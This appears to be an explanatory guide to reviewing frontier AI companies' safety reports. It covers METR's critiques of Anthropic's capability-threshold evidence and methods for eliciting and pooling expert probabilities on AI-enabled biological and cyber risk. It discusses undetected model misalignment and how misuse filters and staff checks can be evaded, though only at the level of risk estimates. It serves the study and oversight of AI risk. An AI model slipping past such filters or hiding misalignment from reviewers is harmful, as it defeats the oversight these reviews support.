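- The survey opened by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached the threshold. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.
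- Five employees first gave more worrying answers. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, and afterwards reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model.
- METR's own controlled trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

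The follow-up with the five employees could have biased the result, even though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Some people will misread any survey question, and they can err in either direction. Anthropic corrected employees who had mistakenly given an alarming answer, but nobody looked for mistakes among the reassuring answers.

Anthropic also miscounted. It had included one of the five among those who thought the model fell short, but told METR privately that this person had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen employees put the chance below 50 per cent and one didn't answer.

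METR again wrote two reviews. In the original, it treats the miscount as a significant issue with the evidence. In the updated one, which it wrote expecting Anthropic to correct the text, it does not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence, and mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. A reader who skipped both would not learn that Anthropic got its most important piece of evidence slightly wrong. METR (2026) recommends the original because it covers the report "as originally received".

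METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence.

An argument for a conclusion that everyone accepts still needs checking, because Anthropic could reuse the argument for its next model, for which the conclusion might be false. A survey whose most reassuring answer is "below 50 per cent" could easily give the same result for a much more dangerous model. The evidence that supports the conclusion also came largely from after the release, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. However, the survey's flaws don't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

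This case also shows a weakness in the grading scale. METR called none of the faults critical because outside evidence still supported the conclusion. Without that evidence, METR said, it would have asked for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the answers had fallen short. A reader who skimmed the review for the word "critical" could think the report had done rather well. Larkfield's reviewers should begin their review with two verdicts, one on whether the report establishes its conclusion and one on whether they believe the conclusion anyway.

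### A claim close to the threshold

In May, METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of AI research, and that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments while humans chose only the direction. By August, Anthropic's policy covered this possibility, because its threshold also counted a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due in substantial part to automated research.

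In November, METR reviewed the part of the August report that applied this threshold. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two, but its private estimate was only just under that. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

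The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. The public statement matched their best guess but left out how close the result was, which can be the most important fact about a threshold claim. If 14 of 30 novices in Larkfield's trial had planned the laboratory work with the model, Larkfield could truthfully say that the result was below its threshold of one half, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 64 per cent.

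Opinion soon shifted. The day after METR published this review and its separate assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

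The August report may still be right, because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, and the filing relied on expectation. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. But a forecast is harder to review than a measurement, and Zinner points out that the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when.

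Waiting for measurements is also a problem, because they show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. On 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. So when a threshold covers both observed and expected changes, reviewers should treat them as two claims and ask the company to write down its forecasts, so that the next reviewers can compare them with what happened.

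### Confidence in the whole argument

METR gives its verdicts in words, and it is not obvious how to combine sixteen of them into one overall verdict. If several reviewers vote on linked claims, their majority verdicts can even contradict one another. The calculation is simpler for a single reviewer and depends on whether the conclusion needs all the claims or only some.

Suppose that the conclusion needs four claims and that a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent. Usually nobody knows whether they are independent, but it is still possible to set a minimum. The chance that at least one claim is false can't be more than the sum of the separate doubts:

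P(all true) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

If a plan's conclusion depends on four claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, the reviewer's confidence in the conclusion should be between 80 and 95 per cent. The upper limit applies if the claims are either all true or all false. A long argument can be weak even when every step looks fairly safe. With twenty such claims, the guaranteed minimum would be zero, and even independent claims would give only 36 per cent.

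Other arguments combine several pieces of evidence for the same claim. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this. Taken alone, two make such a problem "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

Weak evidence can legitimately add up in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models puts the chance of a hidden problem at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If each of the other three lines of evidence cuts the odds to a third, they fall to 1 to 12, 1 to 36 and finally 1 to 108, a chance below 1 per cent. This works only if the three lines could not all be wrong for the same reason. If they share one assumption so completely that the second and third add nothing to the first, the odds stay at 1 to 12, a chance of about 8 per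 cent. The reviewers' main job is therefore to look for shared assumptions, as with Larkfield's filter and its staff checks.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not do serious harm through cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers look for specific reasons a claim might be false, called "defeaters". They found the numbers hard to justify, but the attempt helped improve the safety case.

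Researchers have also had language models play the part of an expert panel that estimates confidence in the most basic claims over several rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but it doesn't make them accurate, because copies of a model are likely to share the same blind spots.

Their most practical suggestion is to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Larkfield's reviewers have at least three: the trial may have been too small, the volunteers may not resemble real attackers, and the staff may never see accounts that get past the filter. The problem with the filter is easy to confirm but would not change the conclusion while the model lacks the dangerous ability. The problem with the volunteers could change the conclusion but is hard to test. The trial's size could also change it, and a new trial with about 80 people in each group would have a 90 per cent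 chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per cent. Larkfield should therefore fund this new trial first.

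## Asking experts for probabilities

A larger trial would show whether Larkfield's model helps novices plan laboratory work, but not how many people a year would try to start an outbreak or how many of them would succeed. To estimate those numbers, the reviewers need expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or other estimates from experts. If they ask informally, the experts may interpret the question differently from one another and will probably be overconfident.

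### Writing the question

Suppose Larkfield claims in its plan that the model would not give "significant help" to a malicious novice, and the reviewers ask eight experts how likely this claim is to be wrong. One expert takes "significant help" to mean a clear explanation and answers 90 per cent. Another takes it to mean a working weapon and answers 1 per cent. The two may agree about what the model would do and differ only in how they read the phrase.

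An answerable question defines an event, a date, the conditions and a unit. The reviewers might rewrite theirs like this:

> Suppose that 1,000 people with a biology degree but no laboratory experience each try to produce a particular harmless virus. Each has a rented laboratory, $20,000 and the March version of Larkfield's model with its filter off. They start on 1 January 2027. How many will have a sample that an independent laboratory has confirmed by 31 December 2027?

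The question now specifies what counts as help, how long the novices have and whether the filter is on, so the experts don't have to guess. The reviewers then ask the same question with a search engine in place of the model. If an expert answers 30 with the model and 20 with the search engine, the expert estimates that the model adds 10 successes per 1,000 attempts. These estimates can be right or wrong even if nobody runs the experiment, as long as somebody could.

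Experts need to be asked separately how many people would attempt an attack and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Otherwise, an expert who thinks attackers are rare may also lower the success estimate, and the final calculation will count that rarity twice.

Experienced researchers leave gaps in their questions too. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a given hacking puzzle was the hardest an AI model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with that model. The experts wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, how skilled they were at using AI, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had solved it once. The researchers had to discard the answers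 of two experts who had misread the question.

### Three protocols

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In the usual procedure, as described in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), each expert sends in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and of the main arguments for higher and lower figures. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Delphi suits experts who can't meet, or who would defer to a famous colleague if they did. Its drawbacks are that three rounds typically take three to four months and that the experts can't question one another directly.

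IDEA is a quicker relative of Delphi that lets the experts talk. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, set out its four steps:

1. Investigate: the experts study the question, clarify its meaning and privately give a first estimate.
2. Discuss: they see one another's estimates and, with a facilitator, compare their evidence and their readings of the question.
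3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the answers mathematically, usually with equal weights.

The IDEA protocol doesn't require experts to agree, so it is useful when the organiser wants to see how far apart they are. Five to nine experts are enough. For each quantity, every expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Hemming and colleagues say that this produces less overconfidence than asking for a 90 per cent range outright.

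The organiser then has to put the ranges on the same footing. Suppose a biologist answers Larkfield's question with a low of 10, a high of 40 and a best estimate of 20, and is 60 per cent confident in that range. To turn it into a 90 per cent range, the organiser stretches each side by 90/60, or 1.5:

Low: 20 − 1.5 × (20 − 10) = 5

High: 20 + 1.5 × (40 − 20) = 50

The Sheffield method, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, ends with a single answer from the whole group. The experts first review the evidence together. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median (the value the truth is equally likely to be above or below) and usually the quartiles, which split the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. The facilitator displays everyone's judgements as curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on what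 a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to that judgement and reads back what it implies, such as a 5 per cent chance of more than 60 successes, so that the group can correct it.

This is the method to use when a risk model needs a single distribution that someone will later have to defend. It depends heavily on the facilitator, because a forceful expert can sway the group. The final curve also doesn't show who disagreed. Larkfield's reviewers would do better with IDEA, because readers of the review should know if the experts are widely split.

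### Private answers before discussion

All three protocols collect private answers before the experts hear what their colleagues think. The FDA's drug advisory committees began adopting a similar precaution in 2007. Members used to announce their votes one after another, and the agency was concerned that early votes were swaying later ones. Members now vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards.

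When committee members vote in turn, early mistakes can spread to later votes. Suppose that each of seven members, judging alone, has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a drug. If the first two are both wrong, the third may have read the data correctly but, seeing two judgements against one, could reasonably go along with them, and so could everyone after that. The chance that the first two are wrong is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), and the committee could then be unanimously wrong. If the members vote independently and simultaneously, the chance that all seven are wrong is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600.

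An organiser should collect estimates before the discussion as well as after it, because simultaneous voting can't undo the influence of hours of discussion before the vote. Murray and colleagues did this with two separate groups. On one of the harder puzzles, three members of one group privately put the criminals' chance of success at 40, 55 and 60 per cent. After talking, they said 55, 60 and 60. In the other group, private answers of 32 and 35 per cent both became 33. The members of each group had moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages had grown from 18 to 25 percentage points, so anyone who had run only one group could easily have mistaken its agreement for knowledge.

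Discussion also corrects mistakes. On the easiest puzzle, one expert, who had probably misunderstood the question, lowered their estimate from 75 per cent to 30, close to everyone else's.

### Overconfidence

Hemming and colleagues tested experts for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to know how many of a new type of aircraft it would lose over the fleet's lifetime. The experts answered 17 questions about the aircraft, mixed with seed questions whose answers the organisers knew or would soon know. Organisers can also use seed questions to give accurate experts more weight. Twenty specialists finished both rounds. Eleven had seen sources for the seed questions, some because they misread the instructions, so the researchers scored only the other nine, on 14 questions.

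The typical expert's 90 per cent ranges contained the truth 5 times out of 14, or 36 per cent. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty well, their ranges would have contained it about 13 times. Neither years of experience nor the experts' ratings of their own expertise predicted which experts did better.

Averaging corrected most of this overconfidence. When the researchers combined the nine experts' distributions with equal weights, the resulting 90 per cent ranges contained the truth 13 times out of 14, or 93 per cent, even before any discussion. If one expert is sure that the answer is between 5 and 10 and another is sure that it is between 20 and 30, the combined distribution stretches from about 5 to 30 and is much more likely to include the truth. The combined ranges were less precise, at about twice the width of a typical expert's, but they better reflected how little the experts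 knew.

Discussion helped eight of the nine experts capture more of the true answers in their ranges, with a typical gain of 18 percentage points, though six still failed a statistical test of accuracy. It barely changed the group's combined ranges, which were already about right, but it improved the questions. One turned out to have two equally valid meanings, so the organisers split it in two.

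The study had only nine people and 14 questions, but Hemming and colleagues note that earlier engineering studies found similar overconfidence. An organiser with very little money could therefore get much of the benefit by emailing the same questions to several experts and averaging the replies, which is a much better use of the budget than paying one eminent consultant for a 90 per cent range.

### How well experts have forecast AI

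In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

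| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |

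Some of these misses share a cause. Todd traces many of his own to one mistaken expectation, that the faster progress that began in 2024 might slow down again. Forecasts over shorter periods went better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with results at the end of 2025. Respondents expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best models reached 40.7. Their worst miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where they expected 62 per cent and the models reached 82. This 20-point underestimate matters because developers use such tests to judge whether a model is dangerous.

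Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about how much AI can help people with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

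| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The trial also tested old models, so it doesn't show that current ones would fail to help.

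These two records suggest dividing the work. AI specialists, including the company's own staff, seem best placed to predict when a model will reach a given score. Skilled forecasters may be better at judging how much that score would change events outside the company, as long as biologists explain which steps novices fail at. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshop participants thought useful estimates require deep knowledge of both the field and AI, and that few people have both. A mixed panel is the practical substitute for such people.

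Company leaders have predicted the pace of AI progress well, but that is a poor reason to trust them about safety. They benefit when investors expect rapid progress and when regulators expect little risk. Even staff with no bad motive can give misleading answers to a badly designed survey, as Anthropic's staff did.

### Estimates of biological and cyber risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports one of the largest elicitations on AI risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do, and with various safeguards.

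The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25 per cent. That fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

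Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' answers, taken literally, then implied a risk of about 1.5 per cent. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different panel about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median was still 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 after the panel learned the results of the laboratory trial. Either the new panel didn't know about o3's result, or people's answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what they will think after the event happens. Reviewers who rely on such conditional estimates should ask again once the condition is met.

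The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. With answers this far apart, no average can give a precise estimate of the risk.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to link scores on hacking tests to the damage that criminals could do. In its pilot, Murray and colleagues told the experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts thought that the models of early 2025 raised this to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest test puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. Much of that spread came from the split between the two groups. One group thought that such a model would greatly help criminals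 with limited skills, while the other thought that real malware development was too messy for the puzzles to reveal much. A trial in which people attempt realistic tasks might settle this disagreement, but more puzzles wouldn't.

The much more ambitious follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack. Nine experts used IDEA to estimate the numbers for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. A full set was 50 estimates per expert (ten quantities at five levels of AI ability), each with a range and reasons. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had ignored that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

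The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each would make and the damage per attack. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. But the quantities matter just as much, since the risk model multiplies all the estimates together. In Larkfield's case, twenty attackers a year with a 1 in 20 chance of success meant one outbreak a year if the AI model helped freely. If one expert expects two attackers and another expects 200, the answer ranges from one outbreak in ten years to ten a year, even if the panel has estimated the 1 in 20 carefully. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures are more useful for showing where experts disagree.

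### Language models as substitute experts

Making fifty estimates is a lot of work for an expert, but a language model can do it in minutes. AI systems have also become very good at ordinary forecasting. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs in a contest that summer, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. But the questions in a safety review are less ordinary. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that they have underestimated AI progress, as people have.

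Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence officer, all played by the same language model. They first asked the panels to estimate AI systems' scores on three hacking tests, so that they could check the answers. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by only about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. But the ranges that the simulated experts gave contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the test, which suggests that language models can be overconfident too.

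The researchers then repeated SaferAI's malware pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human group by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. But agreement with people doesn't prove accuracy, especially when the people disagree this much. On the ransomware attack, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also sometimes rated a more capable AI as less dangerous than a weaker one, which makes no sense given how the question was set up.

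A simulated panel is less diverse than its job titles suggest. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, different characters played by one model gave first answers only 2.4 points apart on average, and the gap shrank to 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same character, their answers differed by 4.8 points, and feedback hardly changed that. An organiser who wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model rather than a different character. Larkfield's own model should not be on the panel, since it could share the blind spots the review is meant to find.

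For now, the safest use of a simulated panel may be to test the questions. According to one of Lorenz and Fritz's briefings, 30 per cent of ransomware victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the amount per paying victim, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Their written reasoning showed this misunderstanding, and most of the gap with the human estimates disappeared once the researchers reworded the question. Larkfield's organiser could find such ambiguities in an afternoon, before taking up the experts' time.

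## Combining the experts' judgements

After the experts answer, the organiser has several different estimates, but a risk model usually takes only one. Suppose Larkfield's organiser asks seven reviewers how likely a serious attempt to start an outbreak is to succeed if the attacker has the model with its filter off. In this invented example, they answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on how the organiser combines them.

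### Three kinds of average

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, here 28.8/7, or 4.1 per cent. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, here 1 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20 per cent becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The organiser turns all seven answers into odds, multiplies them together, takes the seventh root and converts the result back:

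Odds = (0.00100 × 0.00200 × 0.00503 × 0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25)^(1/7) = 0.0115

Probability = 0.0115/1.0115 = 1.1 per cent

The choice between the median and the mean affects how reliable Larkfield's filter must be. If twenty people a year make the attempt, the median estimate allows the filter to miss 1 attempt in 200 while keeping Larkfield within its limit of 1 in 1,000. With the mean estimate, the filter can miss only about 1 in 820.

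The right average depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the mean is correct when one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. If each of the seven reviewers is equally likely to have the right picture of the attackers, the overall chance of success is 4.1 per cent, and more than two thirds of it comes from the reviewer who said 20 per cent. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to low answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it amounts to averaging on a scale of ratios, where the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is about as large as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

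Averaging the experts' estimates gives the wrong answer if they have separate evidence. Suppose two biologists both start out thinking that an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. One runs a laboratory exercise, the other interviews former novices, and each independently arrives at 5 per cent. Each finding multiplies the odds by about five, so together they multiply them by about 27. That brings the chance to about 22 per cent, whereas any average would leave it at 5. Multiplying works only if the evidence is separate, so the organiser needs to know what each estimate is based on.

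Tammet and colleagues also mention "extremising", which means raising the combined odds to a power above one to push the result further from 50 per cent. This has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but an organiser should be very wary of using it for a rare danger, because a power of 1.5 would cut the panel's 1.1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent.

### Answers meant to sway the result

So far the reviewers have all said what they think. But the one who said 20 per cent may want Larkfield to withdraw the model, and may say 90 per cent to make sure it does. A reviewer who likes the company could instead say one in a million.

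| Panel's answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven honest | 4.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Highest answer raised from 20% to 90% | 14.1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Lowest answer cut from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 4.1% | 1% | 0.4% |

One expert who overstates the risk can more than triple the mean. The geometric mean is less sensitive to overstatement but very sensitive to understatement, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

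The median doesn't move in either case, because the reviewer who believes 20 per cent is already above it. This reviewer could move the median only by answering below 1 per cent, which would lower it when the reviewer wants to raise it. The statistician Galton (1907) gave another argument for the median: a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Five of the seven reviewers, for example, think the mean of 4.1 per cent is too high. *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that an average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

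*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) builds on a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin. Suppose each expert only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view. Moulin showed that a rule that treats all experts alike and never rewards a false answer must then be a median, possibly with fixed "phantom" votes added to the real ones. Organisers can sometimes get honest answers by paying for accuracy instead, but Laraki and Varloot point out that this is impossible when the event is far off or catastrophic.

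Unfortunately, the median also gives no extra weight to an estimate backed by a good reason for alarm. Suppose the reviewer who said 20 per cent is the only one who has done this kind of laboratory work, and knows of a commercial kit that lets a novice skip the hardest step. The median would have been the same if this reviewer had said 1.1 per cent. Even if the three most worried reviewers had all said 90 per cent, it would still be 1 per cent.

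The phantom votes partly solve this problem. By placing the right number of them at 0 and 100 per cent, an organiser can turn the median into, say, the second-highest answer, which for this panel is 5 per cent. One alarmist can't raise this result, but two worried reviewers can make it high. The rule would suit an organiser who thinks missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, provided they announce the rule before seeing any answers.

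### Cooke's classical model

All these rules treat the experts as equally good. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. People have since used this "classical model" to study nuclear accidents, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out the calculation. For every question, each expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest value, 50 per cent below the middle one and 95 per cent below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

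The calibration score measures how far an expert's record departs from those shares. Let M be the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers that fell in a range and p the share that should have. The departure D is:

D = 2M × the sum, over the four ranges, of s ln(s/p)

Suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions, and that the truth falls 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four ranges:

D = 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89

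For an overconfident expert, the truth might fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times:

D = 20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)) = 15.0

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom gives 0.83 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second. With ten questions, 0.83 is the best possible score, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer range.

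Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe an expert whose middle value was exactly right on four questions. By convention those answers count in the second range, so the record became 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score fell to 0.39. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good. The table is also only approximate when there are as few as ten questions.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. It measures how much more concentrated the expert's answer is than an even spread over all the plausible values. For a percentage, an answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and a narrower answer of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

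An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Here is an invented panel with a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | Truth in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

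Expert C sounds the most certain but gets no weight. In practice, the software tests different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined answer the best score.

The organiser should then average the experts' whole distributions rather than just their three values. If one expert is nearly sure that a number is between 0 and 1 and another is nearly sure that it is between 10 and 11, averaging the values gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider almost impossible. In a real example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle value of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights.

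### Whether the weights help

An in-sample test scores the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, so it overstates their performance. In an out-of-sample test, researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and score them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used both tests to compare performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They measured success by the product of calibration and information.

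| Test | Studies in which performance weights won |
|---|---|
| In-sample, 33 studies | 32 |
| Out-of-sample, 33 studies | 26 |
| Out-of-sample, 49 studies (2020 update) | 42 |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins out of 33 would happen about once in a thousand tries. But performance weighting won because it produced narrower ranges. In the 2020 update, its average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Still, a safety reviewer who mainly worries about unpleasant surprises has less reason than most people to give up calibration for precision.

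Other researchers have found less of an advantage for performance weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen checked 14 earlier studies by leaving out one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine of them, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

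Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, another says 20 per cent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. In Colson and Cooke's simplified version of the method, the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is a sensible 50 per cent. If a tester removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for tails drops to 32 per cent. The tester then marks the method down for failing to predict the missing tail. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the favourable studies.

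In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, a separate group (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Eight groups of experts, 58 people in all, answered 13 questions. Typical calibration was about the same with equal and performance weights, even though this was an in-sample test. Some versions of the performance weights gave more precise answers. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights are not guaranteed to improve results, and that decision-makers have to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile.

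Experts differ in skill, so equal skill can't be the reason equal weights do well. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 2020 update had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels, where weighting experts by performance would add only noise.

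Performance weighting can also give one expert all the weight, as it did in at least 12 of the 33 studies. Seed questions test skill, so an expert can answer them honestly and then exaggerate on the question that matters. If that expert has all the weight, the other experts' answers can't offset the exaggeration.

### Seed questions about AI

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about future results in the same field, asked in the same form as the real questions. Facts about the past in a neighbouring field are a last resort. They recommend at least 15 questions for a one-day workshop. Larkfield's organiser could ask for estimates of:

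- how many of the next 1,000 attacks by hired testers will get past the filter
- how many novices in each group of the new, larger trial will plan the laboratory work successfully
- how many planted accounts Larkfield's staff will wrongly clear in a month
- what Larkfield's next model will score on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

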